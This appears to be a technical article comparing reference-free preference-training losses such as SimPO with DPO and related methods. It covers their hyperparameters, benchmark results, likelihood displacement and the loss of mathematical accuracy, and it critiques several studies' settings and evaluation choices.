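Meng and colleagues advise a β between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5, but their best values ranged more widely:

| Starting model | β | γ | Target lead per token (γ/β) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
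| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct, pairs relabelled | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

SimPO trains the model to make chosen tokens typically 13% more probable than rejected ones when the target lead is 0.12, and more than twice as probable when it is 0.80. The β in the last row is four times as large, though only the reward model that labelled the answers had changed. So settings that work for one set of pairs may not work for another, even with the same model.

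The learning rate matters too, and SimPO has no reference model to limit the damage if it is too high. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 38.8% at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 44.6% at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 53.7% at 10⁻⁶, but the highest rate also made the model much worse at mathematics. Similar changes had little effect on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. Meng and colleagues measured drift on held-out chosen answers and found it reasonably small, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied data and the general robustness of language models. They concede that the loss does not prevent a model's writing from deteriorating badly even as the loss becomes low.

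In return, each SimPO run took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per processor than a plain DPO implementation on eight H100 processors. Liao and colleagues measured 6.2 hours against nearly 8, with peak memory at about 62% of capacity for SimPO and up to 82% for DPO and some of its variants. As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, DPO can match SimPO's memory use by precomputing the reference model's log-probabilities. All runs on the same dataset can then share that extra computation.

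A SimPO run is faster than a DPO run, but SimPO can take longer once tuning is included. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned SimPO, DPO and nine other methods to compare them with one of their own. A SimPO run took 1.5 hours and a DPO run took 2. But they tried 18 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO, so the full search took 27 hours for SimPO and 6 for DPO. They found that SimPO's chat scores depended heavily on γ, so skipping the search is risky.

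### Other losses of the same kind

SimPO is one of several reference-free methods. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines SFT and preference learning in one loss:

loss = −log p_c − λ · log σ( log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) − log(p_r / (1 − p_r)) )

Here p_c and p_r are the exponentials of the two average log-probabilities, about 0.55 and 0.58 for the worked pair. The first term is SFT on the chosen answer, the second compares the odds of the two answers, and λ sets the balance between the terms. Because the loss includes SFT, ORPO can train a base model without a separate SFT stage, although Meng and colleagues got better results by starting from an SFT model.

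CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) also includes an SFT term, but it compares total log-probabilities without a reference model or a correction for length. At β = 0.1, the worked pair has a scaled difference of 5, so the comparison gets a weight below 0.01 and nearly all the training signal comes from the SFT term. CPO did well in its original use, machine translation, where two answers to the same prompt are likely to have similar lengths. In open-ended chat, it produced long answers. When training started from Mistral Instruct, CPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were 48% longer than SimPO's. CPO scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard (22.6% against 21.0%) but lower on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length (23.8% against 32.1%).

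When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO, their best Llama 3 model kept more of its mathematical ability, but its length-controlled win rate on chat tests fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

SimPER has the simplest loss, with no β, γ or λ to choose. The loss is p_r − p_c, which is about 0.03 for the worked pair.

Other methods keep SimPO's averages and replace the fixed γ with a margin for each pair. α-DPO brings back a reference model to adjust the margin, and α controls the size of the adjustment. Jang and colleagues train a second network to tell chosen answers from rejected ones and derive the margin from its output. Liao and colleagues compute how much the prompt raises each answer's probability, and shrink the margin as the chosen answer's advantage on that measure grows.

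It is hard to say whether any of these methods improves on SimPO, because the published scores disagree so much. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, SimPER beat SimPO in all four settings tested by Liao and colleagues but lost in all four tested by Jang and colleagues. Both studies included Mistral Instruct, where SimPER scored 37.8% in the first and 24.5% in the second. α-DPO beat SimPO in three of four settings in one study and lost in three of four in the other. The 13-point gap between SimPER's two scores is twice the largest lead over DPO that the SimPO paper reported on the same test, even though SimPER has almost nothing to tune.

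### The original lead and the first rerun

SimPO led DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. The table gives the lead in each setting in percentage points, using length-controlled figures for AlpacaEval 2. The "original" columns come from Meng and colleagues and the "rerun" columns from Jang and colleagues.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, original | AlpacaEval 2, rerun | Arena-Hard, original | Arena-Hard, rerun |
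|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 5.3 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 3.8 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct, pairs relabelled | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Instruct | 4.6 | – | 0.2 | – |

The AlpacaEval 2 lead is fairly steady and well above the standard error of a single score, which is at most about 1.5 points. The rerun by Jang and colleagues is good evidence for it, because they were promoting a third method and had no obvious reason to favour SimPO over DPO. Their test was not fully independent, though, because they used the SimPO team's code, datasets and mostly the same ranges of settings. Liao and colleagues also show SimPO ahead, but their scores for DPO and SimPO match the original ones to the decimal in every setting, so they do not count as a second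 measurement.

On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead is large for the two Base models and close to zero for the stronger starting models. The test's 95% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. For Gemma, which method scores higher also depends on SimPO's learning rate. SimPO scored 59.1% at its best rate and 58.3% at two others, while DPO scored 58.9%. Meng and colleagues themselves observe that algorithms differ less as the starting model and the preference data improve.

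The correction for length also accounts for part of the AlpacaEval 2 lead. With the relabelled pairs, SimPO and DPO had the same uncorrected win rate, 47.5%, and SimPO led after the correction because its answers were 11% shorter. In the rerun, DPO's uncorrected rate was very slightly higher. Giving equally good answers in fewer words is an advantage, but a smaller one than a 5.5-point lead suggests. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the two methods tied in all four original settings, although Meng and colleagues consider that test too coarse to separate methods.

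The original study also tuned SimPO more than DPO. It tried 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO, along with several learning rates for each. Even if every combination were equally good, the best of 12 noisy scores would tend to beat the best of three. The study's lowest β for DPO was 0.01. Qu and colleagues later got their best DPO result at the same value, so an even lower β might have done better.

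Meng and colleagues entered their SimPO version of Gemma 2 9B in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. It ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th. They did not enter a DPO version, so these human votes provide little evidence about how SimPO compares with DPO.

### A newer rerun and a newer judge

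Qu and colleagues, whose tests of DPO's β came up earlier, trained both methods again in 2026. Their Llama 3 experiment follows the recipe of the original Llama 3 Base setting, so the two can be compared directly. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Experiment | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original study | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2026 rerun | 6.8% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
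| Qwen3 8B, 2026 rerun | 8.5% | 17.2% | 16.8% |

SimPO's lead on Llama 3 shrank from 3.8 points to half a point, mainly because SimPO scored lower than before. On Qwen3, a newer model, DPO was slightly ahead. Neither gap is large enough on its own to show that one method is better. Without the correction for length, SimPO led by 1.5 points on Llama 3 and trailed by 2.2 on Qwen3.

The new comparison may put SimPO at a slight disadvantage. Qu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method, while the original study tuned the rate for each method and chose 6 × 10⁻⁷ for SimPO in this setting. But if such a small change removes most of SimPO's lead, the lead is not very robust.

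They also tested the SimPO team's released Llama 3 Base models again on Arena-Hard. OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 Turbo version that served as the original judge, so they used GPT-4.1, first on the original questions and then on the hard prompts of a newer version of the test:

| Model | Original questions, original judge | Original questions, GPT-4.1 | Newer questions, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
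| SFT only | 3.3% | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 23.4% | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 15.9% | 16.3% | 2.3% |

With the newer judge, SimPO, DPO and every other preference method tested this way appear to have made the model worse. On the original questions, SimPO still beat DPO by nearly four points, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. On the newer questions, DPO was half a point ahead, with overlapping intervals. The results therefore cast more doubt on whether this kind of preference training improved the model at all than on whether SimPO improved it more than DPO.

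The scores of the two trained models hardly changed on the original questions, while the SFT model's rose eightfold. Answer length doesn't seem to explain this. The SFT model wrote the shortest answers of the three in the original study, so its score could have risen because the older judge favored long answers and the newer one does not. But CPO, which had written the longest answers of any method, came second under GPT-4.1, just behind SFT. The cause may be something else in the style of the answers or a difference in how the two teams ran the test. Qu and colleagues warn that the new scores may not be directly comparable with the old ones, and they left Arena-Hard out of their main results.

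The evidence supports a modest lead for SimPO over DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 when developers tune both methods and start from models of the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 generation. On Arena-Hard, the lead is reliable only for weaker starting models. The one direct comparison cited here on a newer model, Qwen3 8B, shows no lead.

### A recommendation and its basis

In January 2026, Raheja and Pochhi nevertheless recommended SimPO as the default for most developers with moderate computing power and reasonable preference data. They gave three reasons for its success: it corrects for length, it avoids the reference model's unreliable probabilities, and its margin acts as regularisation, limiting how far training can move the model. The last reason is doubtful, because a larger margin, γ, sets a wider target gap between the two answers, and in the original experiments it lowered the probability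 of the chosen answers and eventually made the model worse.

The paper recommending SimPO includes no new experiments, and its only source for SimPO's advantage over DPO is the SimPO paper. Its summary table doesn't match that paper's results. For Llama 3 8B, the table lists length-controlled win rates of 31.5% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO, but the SimPO paper reports 22.0% and 18.2% for the Base version and 44.7% and 40.3% for the Instruct version. The table also shows SimPO slightly improving GSM8K scores, whereas the SimPO paper reports a large drop. The recommendation predates the Qwen3 result and relies on 2024 chat tests of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

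## Why can preference training make a model worse at mathematics?

The drop on GSM8K in the SimPO paper was not specific to SimPO. Meng and colleagues ran the test on all the models they trained, and every method lowered the score of at least one starting model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for SimPO, DPO and four other methods:

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
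|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

These results date from 2024 and concern small models, but DPO and SimPO each lowered Llama 3 Instruct's score by more than a quarter. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, so the lost accuracy was a side effect of training for chat. Relabelling the Llama 3 Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model raised the scores only slightly, to 54.5% for DPO and 55.7% for SimPO, still at least 13 points below the starting model.

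Methods with an SFT term, such as CPO and ORPO, did better on the whole. CPO never lowered a model's score by more than two points, and ORPO raised the scores of both Base models. But RRHF, an older method that also has an SFT term, lowered Mistral Base's score to 4.8%, while KTO, which has no SFT term, raised it by ten points.

Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes: the choice of data, the training settings, and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. They also suggest that training may not make the chosen answers more likely, even though it widens the gap in likelihood between them and the rejected ones.

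### How both answers can lose probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the fall in the chosen answer's probability described earlier "likelihood displacement". It can happen because DPO and SimPO both train on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "2 + 2 = 4" 60% of the time, with "2 + 2 = 5" 20% of the time, and otherwise with something else that is also wrong. Training it to prefer the first answer to the second could end in either of two ways:

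| | "2 + 2 = 4" | "2 + 2 = 5" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome A | 75% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Outcome B | 30% | 1% | 69% |

In both outcomes, the right answer goes from being 3 times as likely as the wrong one to 30 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.58 in both. SimPO's loss is also the same in both, because the two answers have the same number of tokens. Yet the model is right 75% of the time in outcome A and only 30% of the time in outcome B.

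A single small training step shows how outcome B can arise. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g_r the gradient of the rejected answer's. DPO moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − |g_r|²

The chosen answer's lead grows by the difference between these two changes, |g_c − g_r|², which is never negative. But the chosen answer loses probability if g_c · g_r is larger than |g_c|². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and their dot product is 1.8, the chosen answer changes by −0.8 and the rejected one by −2.2. The lead grows by 1.4, although both answers have become less likely.

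### Why near-identical solutions are the hard case

Similar answers tend to have similar gradients, and in mathematics a wrong solution can be almost identical to a right one. For example, changing one token turns the correct "2 + 2 = 4" into the incorrect "2 + 2 = 5". Meng and colleagues credit this point to Pal and colleagues, who proposed the DPO variant DPO-Positive in 2024.

If the preferred answer is "2 + 2 = 4" and the rejected one is "2 + 2 = 5", the opening "2 + 2 =" has the same log-probability in both, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. DPO trains only the choice between "4" and "5", and nothing in the loss keeps the opening likely. In longer solutions, two answers that differ by one arithmetic slip may continue in much the same words. DPO then makes those words more likely after the right step and less likely after the wrong one, although the model's internal state may be nearly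 the same in both places.

Under SimPO, the upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel only if the two solutions are equally long. If the right solution has 200 tokens and the wrong one has 100, each shared token gets an upward push proportional to 1/200 and a downward push proportional to 1/100, so the net push is downward. If the right solution is shorter, the net push is upward. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a loss adds an upward push on the chosen answer if it gives that answer more weight than the rejected one. SimPO does this only when the chosen answer is shorter.

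Similar wording is only a rough guide to which pairs cause displacement. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Edit distance did not predict displacement. A better predictor used the model's hidden states, the vectors that it computes at each token:

score = H_c · H_r − |H_c|²

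Here H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected answer. The formula has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer becoming less likely, with hidden states in place of gradients. Groups with higher scores showed more displacement in every model tested, and in groups with low scores the chosen answers became more likely. Pairs with a long rejected answer and a short chosen one tended to score high. The tests used chat pairs, so the score may work less well for mathematics.

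Training on one pair can also change the probability of related answers in other pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this spillover and names it as a possible cause of displacement. Mathematics datasets may be prone to it when they contain several pairs for the same problem.

### Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin and colleagues examined which answers became more likely in a very simple setting, with one prompt and single-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first fine-tuned three small models on the chosen tokens and then trained each with DPO on one pair of answers.

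Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Variants such as lower-case "yes" gained most, so the shift was harmless. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

This reversal has a geometric explanation. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its hidden state with a vector for that token. Training on this pair moves the hidden state towards the vector for "No" and away from the one for "Never". What the two vectors share, possibly including their negative meaning, cancels out, so the remaining direction can point towards a word with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

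Razin and colleagues saw the same effect in full-length answers when they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

They argue that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics because only a few answers are correct. That is true of final answers, but a full solution can be written correctly in many ways. The model is also very unlikely to reproduce the exact text in the dataset. A 1,000-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Accuracy depends on the combined probability of all correct solutions, which can rise while the probability of one recorded solution falls.

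### Does a reference model prevent displacement?

DPO's reference model does not prevent displacement by itself. Its log-probabilities are constants, so they affect the weight of a pair but not the direction g_c − g_r. If a small step on one pair lowers the chosen answer's probability without a reference model, it also does so with one, though by a different amount. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO, which uses a reference model too.

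The GSM8K results are consistent with this. DPO and SimPO score within a point for Mistral Base and Llama 3 Instruct, but DPO is five points ahead for Mistral Instruct and seven ahead for Llama 3 Base. DPO's reference model may have limited the damage in the last two models, but the losses also differ in length normalisation and settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the reference model's effect.

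In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO and SimPO are both unstable for another reason. They take the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. Under DPO, the derivative for the rejected answer is larger than the one for the chosen answer by a factor of π(y_c)/π(y_r), which rises from 3 to 30 in the "2 + 2" example. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit while the chosen answer's approaches zero. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected answers, and that probability then spreads to answers outside the dataset. They reproduced this in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, where the chosen answers became more likely and then less likely, while the unseen answers became more likely.

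SimPO multiplies the same factor by |y_c|/|y_r|. The rejected answer's derivative still grows without limit if β is smaller than the number of tokens in that answer, as it is for practically any written solution at the usual settings. Yan and colleagues did not train a model with SimPO, so this is only a prediction.

Yan and colleagues' argument depends partly on measuring change in probabilities instead of log-probabilities. The derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are always equal in size, and both shrink as the chosen answer's lead grows. Yan and colleagues also note that the gradients for individual tokens stay on a similar scale. An asymmetry remains because a log-probability cannot rise above zero, so if the lead keeps growing, most of that growth must eventually come from a fall in the rejected answer's log-probability.

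### Adding a term that keeps the chosen answer likely

The usual repair is to train on the chosen answer's own probability as well as on its lead. DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only if the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · [ margin − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_c | x) − log π(y_c | x)) ] )

The margin is DPO's margin before scaling by β, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier worked pair had a margin of 6 in two cases. In the first, the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 2, so there is no penalty and the loss stays at 0.44. In the second, it had fallen by 2, so with λ = 5 the penalty is 10 and the loss rises to 0.91. A reference model can therefore counter displacement if the loss separately compares the chosen answer's log-probability under the trained and reference models.

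A simpler option is to add an SFT term. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this loss:

loss = DPO loss − (α / |y_c|) · log π(y_c | x)

With α = 1, the new term pushes up the log-probability of the worked pair's 100-token chosen answer with a weight of 0.01. The DPO term starts with a larger weight, 0.035 at a margin of 6, but its weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the new term's weight stays the same.

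They started from Llama 2 70B Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, using ten pairs per problem and adding a human-written solution in case the model had not found a correct one. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The trained model wrote the solutions for the next round and also became that round's reference model. They repeated a similar procedure on MATH. The scores were:

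| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the model's correct solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the added term, first round | 73.1% | 17.7% |
| DPO with the added term, last round | 81.6% | 20.8% |

With the same first-round pairs, adding the term raised scores by 11 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH. Running SFT before DPO did not produce the same gains. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, while DPO with the added term made them more likely.

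The rejected solutions also helped, at least on GSM8K. SFT on correct solutions alone made incorrect ones more likely too, and it scored 8 points below the first round of the combined method. On MATH, the gap was less than a point. Repeating the procedure helped more than adding pairs. A second round gave 78.0% on GSM8K, while doubling the pairs in the first round gave 74.8%.

Pang and colleagues built their pairs mostly from the model's own solutions, which already had a reasonably high probability. They do not know whether the added term is necessary when the solutions come from other models. The two sources that describe the added term's effect on rejected solutions differ. Pang and colleagues saw these solutions become less likely on GSM8K, whereas *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the term as raising the log-probability of both chosen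 and rejected solutions.

An SFT term also helps SimPO in mathematics. When Meng and colleagues added one to the version trained on relabelled pairs, its GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering nearly two-thirds of the drop from the original 68.7%. The SFT term also caused the 12-point drop on AlpacaEval 2 mentioned earlier. A developer who cares mainly about mathematics might accept that trade, but these were chat pairs, and the balance could differ for pairs of mathematics solutions.

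Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the rate further than the SFT term did. In mathematics, such a filter might discard pairs that differ by a single error, which could be the pairs that teach the model most about that error.

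### How well does displacement explain the losses?

DPO has also lowered scores when the training data was only mathematics, so chat data can't be the only cause. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, DPO lowered the SFT model's score from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH.

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, found a similar result with Eurus, a family of reasoning models. They collected 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and mixed them with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on four of five mathematics tests, including MATH, where it fell from 32.6% to 28.3%. Its score on LeetCode programming problems fell from 20.0% to 8.3%. But DPO raised the share of mathematics problems that the model solved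 over several turns with feedback, from 28.4% to 32.4%.

KTO and the related method NCA (noise contrastive alignment) improved the Eurus models' performance on the same data. Both assess each answer against a baseline, not only against the other answer in its pair, so they penalize the model when the chosen answer's probability falls. Yuan and colleagues also found that models tended to reason better when the chosen answers ended training with higher implicit rewards. Both findings fit the displacement account, but the second is only a correlation. KTO doesn't reliably prevent the problem, since it lowered the GSM8K scores of three of the four models in the SimPO paper.

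The experiments by Yan and colleagues complicate the account. They trained two Baichuan2 models with DPO on MATH problems, varying the source of the chosen and rejected solutions. The solutions came from the dataset, from the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model, or from a Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the results on MATH and on a second test, SuperCLUE-Math. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 12.2% and 58.8% before DPO, the results were:

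| Chosen from | Rejected from | Change in chosen, per token | Change in rejected, per token | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 14.4% | 64.6% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 9.2% | 61.8% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 12.8% | 57.0% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 9.3% | 52.9% |

The changes are in average log-probability. The version in the first row was the only one to improve on both tests, and the only one in which the chosen solutions became less likely. In the other three, the chosen solutions became more likely, and accuracy fell on at least one test. Yan and colleagues attribute the first version's success to the slow fall in the rejected solutions' probability. That explanation doesn't fit the order of the other three, because the one with the largest fall in that probability scored highest of the three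 on SuperCLUE-Math. The 33-billion-parameter model showed smaller differences, and all four versions scored within two points of the starting model on MATH.

A small fall in the chosen solutions' probability is therefore not a reliable sign of damage. Plain DPO raised Llama 2's GSM8K score by six points while the chosen solutions became less likely. Testing a model's accuracy during training is a better way to tell whether preference training is hurting its mathematics.

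Researchers are still working on displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) stresses how much DPO depends on the SFT model it starts from, and proposes a training procedure with two nested objectives. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that avoid driving the probabilities of both answers towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and related methods, and links it to pairs of similar answers.

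*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding such pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs and takes difficulty into account when ordering the training data. It did better than both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term at training Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, which is again chat data. The direct evidence that displacement lowers mathematical accuracy still comes mainly from 2024 experiments on models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, whose solutions were far shorter than the traces of current reasoning models.

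## What happens when DPO and SimPO are trained on the same reasoning data?

DPO and SimPO tend to score about the same on mathematics when researchers choose suitable settings for both, but their scores can differ widely otherwise. The largest direct comparison found DPO ten points ahead with a small model and SimPO two points ahead with a larger one. SimPO's settings and the way the test extracts answers probably explain much of both gaps.

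### The largest comparison

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A second experiment compared DPO with 19 other preference losses at one model size. The study's roughly 240 training runs all used the same code, optimiser and learning rate, so the preference methods differed only in their loss.

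The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. SFT used the solutions supplied with the dataset, so a comparison between SFT and a preference method also compares two kinds of data. Training was short. By the published settings, each run had three rounds of 400 pairs, or about 150 updates in all. The GSM8K scores were:

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
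|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

DPO beat SimPO by seven to eleven points at the three smaller sizes, but SimPO scored higher at 7B. As model size increased, SFT went from the best of the three methods to almost no gain. Li concludes that rankings from small models do not carry over to large ones, and recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with LoRA (explained below).

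On MATH, the 1.5B models scored 26.5% with DPO and 26.7% with SimPO. The test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the 0.2-point gap is within sampling error. Li interprets the near-tie to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But the comparison has no MATH score for the model before training, so the scores could also be close because 150 updates on grade-school problems had no effect on competition problems under any method.

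A similar pattern appeared on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. The 1.5B model averaged 59.3% before training, 59.2% after DPO and 59.0% after SimPO. The 7B model averaged 68.9%, 68.7% and 68.4%. Neither method did much harm outside mathematics, at least after such short training.

### SimPO's settings

The study used β = 0.1 for both methods and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. A β of 0.1 is DPO's original default, but SimPO's β works on a different scale, and its inventors recommend a value at least 20 times larger.

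The target lead per token is γ/β, which is 5 here but would be 0.5 with β = 2 and γ = 1. The lead is a difference in log probability, so a lead of 0.5 makes a typical chosen token about 1.6 times as probable as a typical rejected one, while a lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable. To reach a lead of 5, the typical rejected token's probability would have to fall below 0.7%, even if the model gave every chosen token a probability of 1. Language models give the typical token in any sensible solution to a school problem a higher probability than that, so training could reach the target only by making the model assign the rejected text probabilities as low as those of nonsense.

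The weight that each pair gets in SimPO's gradient is σ(γ − β × lead), where the lead is the chosen answer's average log-probability minus the rejected one's:

| Lead per token | Weight at β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

With the usual settings, a pair loses most of its influence once the model has learned it, but with Li's settings it keeps almost as much influence as a new pair. Almost nothing then limits how far the loss pushes the model, much like the unlikelihood training that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat a single word. The small β also shrinks every gradient, but the study used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that largely undoes such scaling.

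The training curves fit this account. Li's curves for the 0.5B model show that SimPO's loss stayed high and noisy in training and flat on held-out pairs, while DPO's fell. At these settings, SimPO's loss is 0.97 when the two answers are level and still 0.91 when the chosen one leads by 1 in average log-probability per token, so it was unlikely to fall much.

Li defends the lack of tuning by saying that each of the 20 losses ran with its published defaults, as a practitioner would run it. This isn't true of SimPO, whose runs at 1.5B and below used DPO's β. Those results show that SimPO does badly with that value, but they don't show how it would do with its own.

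Poor settings cannot fully explain the result, since SimPO gained ten points at 7B with the same β and γ. The explanation also depends on how the test parses an answer.

### Formatting and the result at 7B

Li's main scores use strict matching, which accepts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. A second, flexible score searches the text for a number. The study reports both for its original runs, before the correction to the random seeds described below:

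| Model size | DPO, strict | SimPO, strict | DPO, flexible | SimPO, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 43.4% | 49.8% | 43.1% |
| 3B | 16.5% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B | 83.9% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 81.0% |

DPO leads SimPO on the flexible score at all three model sizes, by four points at 7B. The ranking reverses only under strict matching.

Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, and suggests that training without a reference model helps a large model learn the expected format. SimPO's strict score at 7B is 4.9 points above its flexible one, which Li interprets as exceptionally good formatting. The gap could also mean that the SimPO model sometimes kept writing after it had answered. In the standard version of the test software, strict matching takes the number after a fixed marker, while flexible extraction takes the last number in the text, so a model that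 gives the right answer after the marker and then writes another number can pass the first and fail the second.

The 3B results depend on formatting even more. Before any training, that model scored 10.7% on strict matching and 62.9% on flexible matching. SFT and DPO raised the strict score, but all three methods lowered the flexible score by about 20 points, to 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. The prompts also differed between model sizes. Li put eight worked examples before each question at 1.5B and 7B but none at 0.5B, and worked examples show a model which format to use.

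### Random seeds and LoRA

A two-point lead at 7B amounts to 26 of the 1,319 test problems, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size. Repeated training runs would help determine whether it did, but the study has no real repeats of DPO or SimPO at 7B.

The cause was a software fault that Li found and disclosed. The component of PyTorch, the training library, that orders the data ignored the random seed, so runs with different seeds used the same data in the same order and produced the same scores. Li fixed this and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's lead over SimPO grew from 7.7 to 10.4 points, far more than the spread between runs. At 3B, two distinct runs of DPO scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The 7B runs kept the fault, so their reported spread of zero does not show that the results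 are stable. If runs at 7B vary even half as much as those two did, a two-point gap from one distinct run per method cannot show which method is better.

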